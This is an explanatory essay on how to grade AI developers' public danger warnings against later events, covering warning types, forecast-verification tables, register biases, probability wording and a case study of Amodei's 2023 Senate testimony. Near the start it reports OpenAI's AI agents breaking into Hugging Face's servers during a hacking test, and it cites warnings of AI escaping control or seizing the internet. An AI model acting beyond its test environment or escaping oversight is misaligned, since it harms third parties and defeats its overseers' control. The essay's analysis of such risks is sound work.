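# Scoring AI developers' danger warnings against what happened later

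## What counts as a danger warning, and what it means to score one

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public about their own technology since at least 2019. They have said that it could spread propaganda, disrupt elections, help people make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks and, most seriously, escape human control. Here, a danger warning is a public, dated statement by a developer that AI can, or will be able to, cause serious harm. Some of the deadlines in these statements have now passed, so those warnings can be compared with what happened.

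People who compare AI developers' warnings with later events reach opposite conclusions, sometimes from the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, dismissed the break-in as part of a messaging campaign that began in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* uses the same break-in as its main evidence against people who doubt the danger.

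Most arguments in this debate rest on one or two remembered cases. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalled that "nothing happened" after OpenAI finally released its 2019 model, and she judged Anthropic's warnings about its 2026 model, Claude Mythos, by that precedent. On the other side, Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, relied mainly on Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Bregman contrasted him with the commentator Ed Zitron, whose predictions have fared badly. But Bregman also points out that Kokotajlo had no job in the AI industry in 2021, so his success is evidence about him, and perhaps about his method of extending trend lines, rather than about the reliability of OpenAI or Anthropic.

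### Whose statements count

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the companies whose chief executives called for slower development in September 2026. Meta, which trains its own large models, is also a frontier developer.

Deciding who speaks for such a company is harder. Official publications clearly count, and so do chief executives' statements about their company's work. Other cases are less clear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Christiano was speaking in his personal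 capacity, so the forecast is his and not OpenAI's. The same goes for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent.

The drawback of this strict rule is that companies get no blame for their employees' bad predictions and no credit for good ones. A looser rule would be worse, because a large company will nearly always employ somebody who predicted whatever happened.

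### Four kinds of statement

Writers on both sides tend to group different kinds of statements together. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, combined warnings about lost jobs and loss of control with Bill Gates's 2004 assurance that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars, and found that none had come true. The statements about spam and Mars are promises, not danger warnings. The warnings about lost jobs and loss of control also differ from each other in what would make them true.

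A **forecast** is a claim that AI will have some ability, or cause some harm, by some time ("by 2026 models will"). According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI predicted in mid-2026 that by March 2028 AI systems would essentially design and train their successors with little human involvement. OpenAI treats this as a goal. The prediction becomes a danger warning only when someone links it to a claim about harm, as Anthropic does when it links the same development to loss of control.

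Nobody can mark a forecast wrong before its deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Olson responded with a survey of 6,000 executives, in which 90 per cent of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. The survey is a fair reason to doubt the forecast, but it cannot show that Amodei was wrong, because the forecast runs until January 2031.

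A **capability finding** describes what a model can do now. In its announcement of Mythos, which Newport quotes at length in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Anthropic said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Both findings were true or false on the day Anthropic published them, and outside testers with access to the model can check them.

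Such an ability leads to damage only if someone with access and a motive uses it against a target with weak defences. Marcus observed in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months after the announcement, the world had not ended and Anthropic was selling the model with guardrails. Neither observation shows that Mythos could not find the flaws.

Some capability findings are about what a model helps people do. Researchers measure this as *uplift*, which is how much more successful people are at a task with an AI model than a control group is without one. If 30 per cent of people with the model complete a laboratory procedure and 20 per cent of the control group do, the uplift is ten percentage points.

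A **precaution** is an action ("we will not release this yet"). For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected companies. A year earlier, in May 2025, it had activated stricter safeguards for a version of Claude, its general-purpose model. The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026) accurately explains that Anthropic did this because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help a person with basic scientific training design a biological weapon, though Anthropic had not shown that it could. Such decisions usually depend on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold may apply the safeguards anyway.

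Precautions can be sensible even when harm is unlikely. Suppose a developer delays a release whenever it sees a 5 per cent chance of serious misuse, and its estimates are accurate. In 19 cases out of 20, no serious misuse would have occurred even without the delay. The policy may still be justified, depending on how bad the twentieth case would be. If a model is released after a delay and no serious misuse follows, that is therefore only weak evidence that the delay was a mistake.

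A **conditional warning** ties the harm to something that people do or fail to do ("unless safeguards are added"). On 12 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Amodei cautioned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months. His 2023 testimony to the US Senate about biological weapons had the same form. The window for the 2026 warning runs from March to September 2027, but the condition makes it hard to score. If AI agents have not seized control of the internet by October 2027, Amodei may have been wrong or the companies may have listened, so scoring the warning will require establishing what the companies did.

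A single announcement often contains more than one of these. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos combined a capability finding with a precaution. Each needs its own verdict, because the precaution could be excessive even if the finding was accurate, or prudent even if the finding was somewhat overstated.

### Setting warnings against outcomes

The problem of judging warnings arose much earlier in weather forecasting. On 20 March 1948, a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without any official forecast. Five days later, meteorologists at the base saw very similar conditions and issued a tornado forecast, and another tornado hit the base that evening. The first tornado was a miss, meaning a harm that no warning preceded, and the second was a hit.

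The other two results are a false alarm, which is a warning not followed by harm, and a correct silence, which is a period with neither warning nor harm. The table shows all four results for a weather station over 1,000 days, using invented numbers.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 8 days | False alarm: 32 days |
| **No warning** | Miss: 2 days | Correct silence: 958 days |

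This station gave warning of eight tornadoes out of ten, but four out of five of its warnings came to nothing, so an admirer and a critic can each cite a true figure. Counting correct days doesn't help either, because the station was correct on 966 days and a rival who never issued a warning would have been correct on 990. The station is useful because tornadoes struck on 20 per cent of the days with a warning and on about 0.2 per cent of the days without one.

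A second station could have the same top row but a different bottom row, with tornadoes on 192 of the 960 days without a warning. It would still have 8 hits and 32 false alarms, but its warnings would be worthless, because a tornado would be just as likely on a day without a warning as on a day with one. Someone who had collected only the warnings could not tell the two stations apart. Arguing from remembered warnings about AI has the same problem, however many one remembers.

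The two stations differ in their *base rate*, which is how often a given kind of event happens anyway. At the first station it happens on 1 per cent of days, and at the second on 20 per cent. Base rates matter a good deal for AI warnings. A developer who warns that criminals will send fraudulent emails next year deserves almost no credit for being right, because criminals would have sent them without AI.

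The bottom row also keeps forecasters from looking good just by warning more readily. Doing so usually produces more hits and fewer misses, but also more false alarms. A forecaster could therefore score well by warning constantly if only hits counted, or by never warning if only false alarms counted.

For AI, the bottom row of the table, misses and correct silences, is hard to fill in. Misses can at least be identified in principle. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger lies in present harms such as job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power, not in the distant threats that AI companies keep raising. In the table's terms, she is partly accusing the developers of misses. That accusation holds only for harms they didn't warn about, and Amodei did warn about job losses. Correct silences are harder to count because AI has no natural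 unit like the day. Someone first has to list possible harms and periods, including harms that nobody warned about.

In the right-hand column, "no harm" can only mean that no one noticed any harm. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in full, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of all threats.

A warning that states a probability needs a different test. If Coxon gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade and humanity survives, the outcome doesn't refute him, because his own estimate made survival likely. Probabilities can be tested for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of a hundred events, about ten happen. There is no such series for extinction, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk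 Conversation* dismisses the percentages as guesswork. The nearest substitute is a speaker's calibration on smaller events with earlier deadlines, but no one knows how far skill at forecasting those would carry over to extinction.

### True, reasonable, sincere

Even when a warning is precise and its deadline has passed, one can ask three different questions about it, and much of the dispute comes from answering one as though it were another.

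One way to score a warning is to ask whether it was true. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, on this question. Clark thinks that well-informed forecasts of AI risks do come true at some point, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. A prediction that something will happen "at some point" can never be proved false, so timing, scale and severity are where a warning can go wrong.

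A scorer can also ask whether the warning was reasonable when the developer made it. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain may have read the evidence correctly even if the day stays dry. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argued that expert assessments and benchmarks (standard tests of ability) had given grounds, before the July break-in, to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. If so, a developer who warned of one in June 2026 would have been reasonable even if the agents had never left the test environment.

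Finally, one can ask whether the speaker was sincere, which is what the press mostly argues about. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, the academic who mocked the Mythos announcement, told reporters that the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like marketing before they sell shares to the public. Big Technology replies that such warnings would be very poor marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses in data centre construction just when the companies most need to grow. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it.

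Serazio seems right, and his point shows why sincerity is a poor guide to whether a warning will come true, since even a cynical one can. Ingram similarly observes in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that people who invoke the fable of the boy who cried wolf against AI companies nearly always leave out that the wolf came.

Motive does matter while outsiders cannot check a claim. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary. Readers of the redacted report have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen the rest, and Anthropic's commercial interests bear on that decision. Those interests matter much less once the evidence is public or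 the deadline has passed. From here on, scoring a warning therefore means judging whether it was true and reasonable, not whether the speaker was sincere. Public statements and later events can show a good deal about whether a warning was right or well founded, but very little about what the speaker privately believed.

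## Compiling a dated register of warnings, and the biases in choosing them

Scoring developers' warnings first requires a list, or register, of them that doesn't depend on memory. The compiler has to decide which warnings to include before looking at which came true.

Developers issue warnings in testimony to legislatures, safety policies, blog posts, interviews and system cards (the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks). According to Mint's *AI race*, Anthropic also warned of existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies have legal reasons to list in a prospectus whatever could go wrong for investors, so a warning there may be weak evidence that the danger is likely. Interviewees answer on the spot and journalists choose which sentences to print, so a register compiled from interviews will probably contain looser and more dramatic claims than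 one compiled from system cards.

### What an entry contains

Each entry needs the speaker's exact words and role, the date, the audience, an archived copy of the original, and any deadline, condition or level of confidence the speaker stated. The table gives the main fields for three warnings from September 2026, quoted by Reuters and in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

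| Speaker and role | Words | Deadline | Condition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | A swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | March to September 2027 | More work on safeguards (in paraphrase only) | "Could" |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | "AI could kill all humans" | September 2036 | None | Over 10 per cent |
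| Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI | "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible" | None | "If we do not act" | "Entirely possible" |

Only the first row belongs in a company's score, because Hubinger gave his percentage as a personal view and Ball was writing a personal essay. The condition about safeguards in that row comes from Reuters's paraphrase, and the sentence Reuters quotes has no "unless". The compiler therefore has to check Amodei's essay for the condition.

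A warning's exact wording can change how it is scored. In his January 2026 warning about office work, as reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level jobs. This is easy to misremember as a claim that those jobs would vanish, but AI can disrupt a job without abolishing it.

The same warning shows why a register needs a rule for repeats. Amodei's January essay repeated several of his earlier warnings (Fortune, 2026). He had already said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the compiler keeps only the latest version, the deadline slides from 2030 to January 2031, and a speaker who renews a warning every year never reaches the deadline. A sensible rule is to keep the first version with its first deadline, note plain repeats under it, and open a new, linked entry when the speaker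 changes the deadline or the substance. Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence changes, but the compiler should still score the earlier forecast at its original deadline.

People also repeat old warnings years later. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* reported that when Elon Musk joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he pointed to his 2014 post that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The register should date this warning to 2014, before Musk's company xAI existed.

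### How the choice of claims tilts the result

The crudest bias comes from choosing claims after their outcomes are known. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions*, gathered confident technology forecasts from 1940 onwards and acknowledges choosing ones that had not come true by their due dates. Such a list is useful for studying how forecasts fail, but its low success rate doesn't show how often forecasters are right. The same bias favours forecasters when, after a disaster, people search for someone who predicted it.

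Choosing famous claims can also bias the register in either direction. Claims that were famous from the start were probably startling, and startling claims tend to come true less often than dull ones, while claims that became famous years later usually did so because they were right. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, cites the economist Tyler Cowen's advice not to judge past thinkers by those who became famous for successful predictions. For AI developers the first effect is probably stronger, because their best-known warnings made headlines at once. News coverage also favours the newest claims. MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian account of six AI statements that The Guardian put to experts, includes statements by Amodei and Hubinger that were made within four days of each other and can't be graded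 yet.

Press paraphrases usually make developers look more alarmist, and more often wrong, than they were. The Korea Times' article on Amodei's warning says that agents "might be able to" take over the internet unless companies do more about safeguards. The summary above the article says they "could" and omits the condition. A compiler who logs both versions records one warning twice, once in a stronger form than the original.

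Counting repeats gives extra weight to whatever a speaker says most often, so it lowers the score if that claim is false and raises it if it is true. The software company Keenable published two versions of its list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. The version with one prediction per person has 29 entries, and the version that counts every statement has 44, six of them from Musk. The repeats had their own wording or deadlines, which is an argument for counting them, but the 44 entries are not independent tests.

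Finally, a list of warnings leaves out reassurances. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI could go "very badly", according to ABC News. Earlier that year, the celebrity news site TMZ asked him for the odds that AI wipes out humanity, and he answered "very low", The BL:UF reported. The two statements are compatible, but logging only the first would make Altman look more alarmed than he is, and would omit a reassurance that would count against him if it proved wrong.

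To see how much these choices can matter, suppose a developer has issued 40 public warnings whose deadlines have passed. Ten appeared in official documents, each with a date, and seven of those came true. Another ten came from interviews and had no clear date, so the compiler had to assume dates for them. Two of those came true. The other 20 are repetitions of one claim, that AI would cause a national power cut by 2025, which the chief executive made in 20 interviews and which proved false.

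| Inclusion rule (invented figures) | Warnings | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| Each distinct claim once | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Official documents only | 10 | 7 | 70% |

A critic could report 23 per cent and the company 70 per cent without either misstating a fact. The middle rule seems best for most purposes, because it doesn't count one mistake 20 times or leave out everything the chief executive said outside official documents. But the compiler has to choose it before seeing the results.

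### Harms that nobody warned of

Even a carefully compiled register of warnings leaves out harms that developers didn't warn about, which makes their record look better than it is. To correct this, the compiler has to start from harms that occurred and check whether developers had warned of each one.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes two existing lists of harms, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *RiskNet* (2026) is a much larger collection, with hundreds of thousands of reports. A compiler could draw a random sample of harms from one of these, establish when each first became public, and search for warnings in everything developers had published before that date. Picking the harms from memory would again favour famous ones. Even a random sample will underrepresent harms that happen in private, because all three collections depend heavily on news reports.

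The search also needs a rule for what counts as a match. A statement that "AI may be misused" fits almost any harm, so a developer could publish a long list of vague dangers and never be scored as missing a harm. A fair rule would require the warning to describe the same kind of harm as the one that occurred, arising in roughly the same way.

Meredith Whittaker's complaint looks weaker after such a check, on surveillance and concentrated power as well as on jobs. In his January 2026 essay, as extracted by Axios, Amodei called AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifying, with China's surveillance state as the main example. He also named AI companies as a risk because of the computing power they control and the number of people they reach. So for harms that arose after January 2026, it would be wrong to say that developers had ignored these subjects. Showing the same for earlier harms would require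 earlier warnings, and a warning about the Chinese state is a poor match for, say, an employer who uses AI to monitor staff.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a more promising candidate for a miss, but the evidence does not yet support calling it one. Amodei's essay comes closest to mentioning it when it says that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users. That describes deliberate manipulation, whereas people can become dependent on a chatbot without anyone intending it. The remark also came too late to count as a warning of anything that happened between 2023 and 2025. Outside the industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, including as companions and lovers. But he was not speaking for a frontier developer, and predicting such relationships is different from warning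 that they will do harm.

The register should list emotional dependence as unresolved until someone has searched the system cards, safety policies and research papers that the main developers published before the first reported cases. One specific passage would change the entry from a miss to a hit. If that passage was deep in a technical document that few users would open, the entry should note this under "audience", because a warning that never reached the people at risk was of little use to them.

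### Earlier attempts to grade whole bodies of predictions

Kurzweil has been unusually willing to attach dates to his forecasts, and others have checked them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) drew 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Eighteen people volunteered to grade them and nine did so, giving 531 verdicts on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so even those who stopped early had graded a random sample. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two years' grace and told the graders not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt or mark down trivial ones.

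The first group of volunteers judged 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30 per cent and 57 per cent. Armstrong contrasts both results with Kurzweil's own claims to have got 102 out of 108 right, or 127 out of 147. The two groups graded almost exactly the same statements, so the gap between them must come from the graders or their instructions. The second group was not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, which may explain part of the gap.

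That instruction is relevant to a problem commenters raised about the results, which is that predictions can depend on each other. If three predictions depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, a grader can count one error or four. Someone could also make a thousand predictions of computer speed, one for each consecutive minute, and nearly all would succeed or fail together.

In a follow-up on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements on a five-point scale. Their verdicts on a statement typically lay about one point from the average, and they were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Kurzweil did worse this time. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives 24 per cent true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false.

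Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to avoid the bias of fame, so he asked the research group Arb to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, pulled out every prediction it could find and had contractors help with the scoring. The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The strictest set contains only technology predictions that had a definite date and that the scorers thought were hard to make at the time.

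| Author | All: right / wrong / unclear | Share right | Strictest set: right / wrong / unclear | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 5 / 1 / 4 | 83% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 6 / 5 / 2 | 55% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0% |

The stricter rule nearly doubles Asimov's score and reduces Heinlein's to zero, so stricter rules do not consistently favour forecasters or their critics. However, the stricter rule leaves very few cases. The percentages also exclude unclear predictions, and counting those as failures would cut Asimov's 83 per cent to 50. Karnofsky reports no figure for agreement between the scorers, and he disagrees with some of their scores himself. One of Clarke's correct predictions, about communications satellites, no longer qualified for the strictest set after a scorer lowered its difficulty rating, and Karnofsky thinks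 the lower rating is wrong.

Arb offered five dollars for every cell in its data that a reader's correction led it to change. An earlier project shows why this was sensible. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of AI predictions and concluded that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts' forecasts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. A register of danger warnings will contain similar mistakes, and outsiders can find them only if the compiler publishes every entry and every verdict.

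### Existing registers

No systematic register of AI developers' danger warnings appears to exist as of late 2026. The closest projects cover other speakers or other kinds of claim. The *AI Prophecy Index* (2025) tracks 56 forecasts by three individual researchers, none of whom speaks for a frontier developer. *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, by Grady, lists forecasts about advanced AI and jobs that have failed or are still open, but not those that came true.

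Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) comes closer because it has written inclusion rules and a section on risk. But most of the eight entries in that section come from academics and critics of the industry, not from developers. The scoring rules are also lopsided. They count a mistaken prediction that something would happen as "wrong", but usually don't penalise a mistaken prediction that it wouldn't, because the forecaster was being cautious. The unnamed compilers list their own accuracy as 100 per cent, based on one graded prediction.

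The best example to follow is probably the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field. It publishes forecasts for the next twelve months, then grades every one in public and gives reasons. It has made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69, with half credit for those that were partly right. The report grades its own forecasts, but it cannot quietly drop the failures because readers already have the full list. No such list exists for the developers' warnings, which are scattered across years of documents and interviews. A compiler would have to assemble it afterwards, already knowing the outcomes of many of the warnings.

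## Turning vague and conditional warnings into claims that can be graded

A compiler who already knows what happened can also bias the result when interpreting a warning. Suppose a chief executive warns that AI may soon let criminals empty people's bank accounts unless banks act. A sympathetic compiler can count a single fraud as proof, while a hostile one can call the warning false because nearly everyone still has their money. To prevent this, the compiler rewrites each warning as one or more *propositions*, precise claims with a deadline and a stated test of truth, and fixes their wording before anyone gathers evidence about the outcome.

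The compiler starts from the speaker's exact words and splits the claim into links. In the bank example, AI must be able to imitate a customer well enough to pass the bank's checks, criminals must be able to get that AI, some of them must try it, and money must go missing. Suppose the speaker thinks the first link is 80 per cent likely, and the later links, each given the ones before it, are 75, 90 and 50 per cent likely. The chance of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27 per cent. A speaker can therefore be confident about the ability and still expect that no money will go missing, so the compiler writes a separate proposition for each link and notes in the entry which links the speaker asserted.

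The compiler then assigns each proposition a deadline and a probability range, and notes any condition the speaker attached. The last step is to write a *resolution criterion*, the observation that will decide whether the proposition came true. For the ability to imitate customers, the criterion might be that by the end of 2025 an AI voice gets past a large bank's telephone checks in at least half the attempts in a published test. The criterion also has to cover the case where nobody ran such a test.

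Graders compare the evidence with the criterion and choose one of five grades.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The observation in the criterion occurred by the deadline |
| Partly borne out | Only a weaker observation, also written down in advance, occurred by the deadline |
| Not borne out | The deadline has passed, and evidence that would probably have revealed the event does not show it |
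| Still open | The deadline has not passed and the event has not occurred |
| Cannot be graded | The words allow no fair criterion, or the necessary evidence is missing or secret |

These grades describe events, not the quality of the speaker's judgement, so even a reasonable forecast can earn "not borne out".

### Putting numbers on "may" and "serious possibility"

Intelligence agencies faced the problem of vague odds long before AI companies did. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department reader asked him what odds this meant. Kent had in mind a 65 per cent chance of an attack, while the reader and his colleagues had assumed a much lower one. Kent then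 asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30, each with a margin on either side. Kent deliberately gave no number to "possible" and listed "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. He wanted writers to keep these words for events whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and he eventually gave up trying to get an agreed vocabulary.

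In the same period, David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He asked the analysts for a percentage for each of 41 expressions and gave the policy officers a simplified questionnaire. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 per cent of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer. Only 16 of the 41 expressions met this standard. The table gives the analysts' answers for some of them.

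| Expression | Most common answer | Share of analysts within ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

For "serious possibility", the answers ran from about 25 to 95 per cent, so the word "serious" had done little to narrow the meaning.

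Reading "may" as 40 to 60 per cent on the strength of this survey is risky, because when respondents marked a range, Wark recorded only its midpoint. Someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 per cent was therefore recorded as 50, the same as someone who meant even odds. Speakers also use these words for much smaller chances. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that AI "could" kill all humans and put the chance at over 10 per cent, which is far from the analysts' usual reading of "could". A range of 10 to 60 per cent for "may", "might" and "could" is safer, and any later calculation should use both ends. If the speaker gives a number, that number replaces the range.

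The survey is also limited because its respondents were American officials who handled such language at work. Readers of a newspaper story about AI may well disagree more than they did. The policy officers also tended to choose lower numbers than the analysts. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80 per cent and the analysts' was 90. Policy officers were the intended readers, so the warning apparently seemed weaker to them than it was meant to be.

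Vague dates cause a similar problem. When Wark asked what "next few years" meant, 19 per cent of respondents chose two to three years, 30 per cent two to four and 34 per cent two to five. The deadline for a 2023 warning about the next few years could therefore be 2026 or 2028. The compiler can reasonably use the latest date that many readers would accept, provided the same rule applies to every speaker.

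### When the condition does not hold

Suppose the banks in the example tighten their checks and no accounts are emptied. The chief executive had said "unless banks act", so the condition for the harm was not met. There are three ways to treat such a warning, and each has a drawback.

If a warning's condition isn't met, the compiler can void the warning, so that it counts neither for nor against the speaker. People who make conditional bets often do this, and it requires no guesswork. But voiding discards the warnings that people heeded, including the most useful ones. The remaining warnings are disproportionately ones that people ignored, perhaps because the danger looked small. A speaker could also avoid being wrong by adding "unless we act" to every forecast.

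Another option is to grade only the part that doesn't depend on the condition. Tighter checks may stop criminals from taking money, but they don't stop AI from imitating a voice, so graders can still test that ability. This leaves the harm ungraded, though, and the harm is usually what the audience cared about. A speaker could build a good record on abilities while being wrong every time about what people would do with them.

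The remaining option is to estimate what would have happened if the banks had done nothing. Graders might look at banks that were slow to act, or at a test with the new checks switched off. This method comes closest to testing what the speaker claimed. It is also the easiest to abuse, because graders without a good comparison will fall back on their existing opinions about AI, which the exercise is supposed to test. Slow banks may also be a poor comparison if they were slow because they had few customers worth targeting.

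A reasonable default is to grade the unconditional part of every warning and leave the rest ungraded, unless a good comparison exists. Grades that rest on an estimate of what would have happened should carry a label so that readers can exclude them. The condition also needs a criterion, because "banks act" could mean that one bank changed its software or that every bank did, and the choice may determine whether the warning counts.

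### Independent graders

The person who wrote the criteria should not also decide the grades. At least two other people should grade each proposition from the same file of evidence and record their verdicts before they confer. Where possible, the file should leave out the speaker's name, since graders may go easier on a company they admire. Graders will often recognize the speaker of a famous warning anyway, but leaving out the name helps with the others.

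The compiler should publish how often the graders agreed, which Karnofsky's account of the science-fiction writers' predictions omitted. A simple percentage can overstate how reliable the graders are. Suppose two graders each judge 50 propositions. They agree that 38 were not borne out and that 4 were, and they disagree on the other 8, with each grader marking 4 as borne out. They agree 84 per cent of the time. But each grader marked 42 of the 50 as not borne out, and at that rate they would agree about 73 per cent of the time by chance.

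A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is low despite 84 per cent agreement because the graders agreed on only 4 of the 12 propositions that at least one of them thought had come true. With five grades, a weighted version of kappa can treat "borne out" against "partly borne out" as a smaller disagreement than "borne out" against "not borne out".

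When agreement among graders is low, the compiler should recheck the wording of the criterion. If the graders read it differently, the compiler should rewrite it and have new graders judge the proposition. If they read it the same way but weighed the evidence differently, the compiler should publish both verdicts.

### What Amodei told the Senate in July 2023

Grading Dario Amodei's warning to the US Senate about biological weapons requires every step of this procedure. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. He wrote that some steps in making biological weapons required specialised knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

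He then extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years. He saw a "substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". He added that this "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

At the hearing itself, Amodei left the condition out of his opening remarks, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He also made the consequence sound more concrete by speaking of "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Fox News quoted the sentence as he spoke it, without the condition. Later in the hearing he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Wark's analysts usually took "likely" to mean about 70 per cent, and few people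 would read "substantial risk" as that high. When Senator Josh Hawley asked for recommendations, Amodei named 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024", and brought back a version of the condition.

Press reports made the claim stronger in some places and weaker in others. The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of biological weapons, but kept the words "substantial risk" further down. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* used the near end of the range, "in as little as two years". It also reported a prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop such weapons, which requires less than filling in every missing piece. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) put weapons of mass destruction in the same sentence as AI overtaking human intelligence,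 although Amodei had treated the danger to humanity from autonomous AI as a separate, longer-term risk. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) was milder than the original, reporting only a "potential risk in the medium term".

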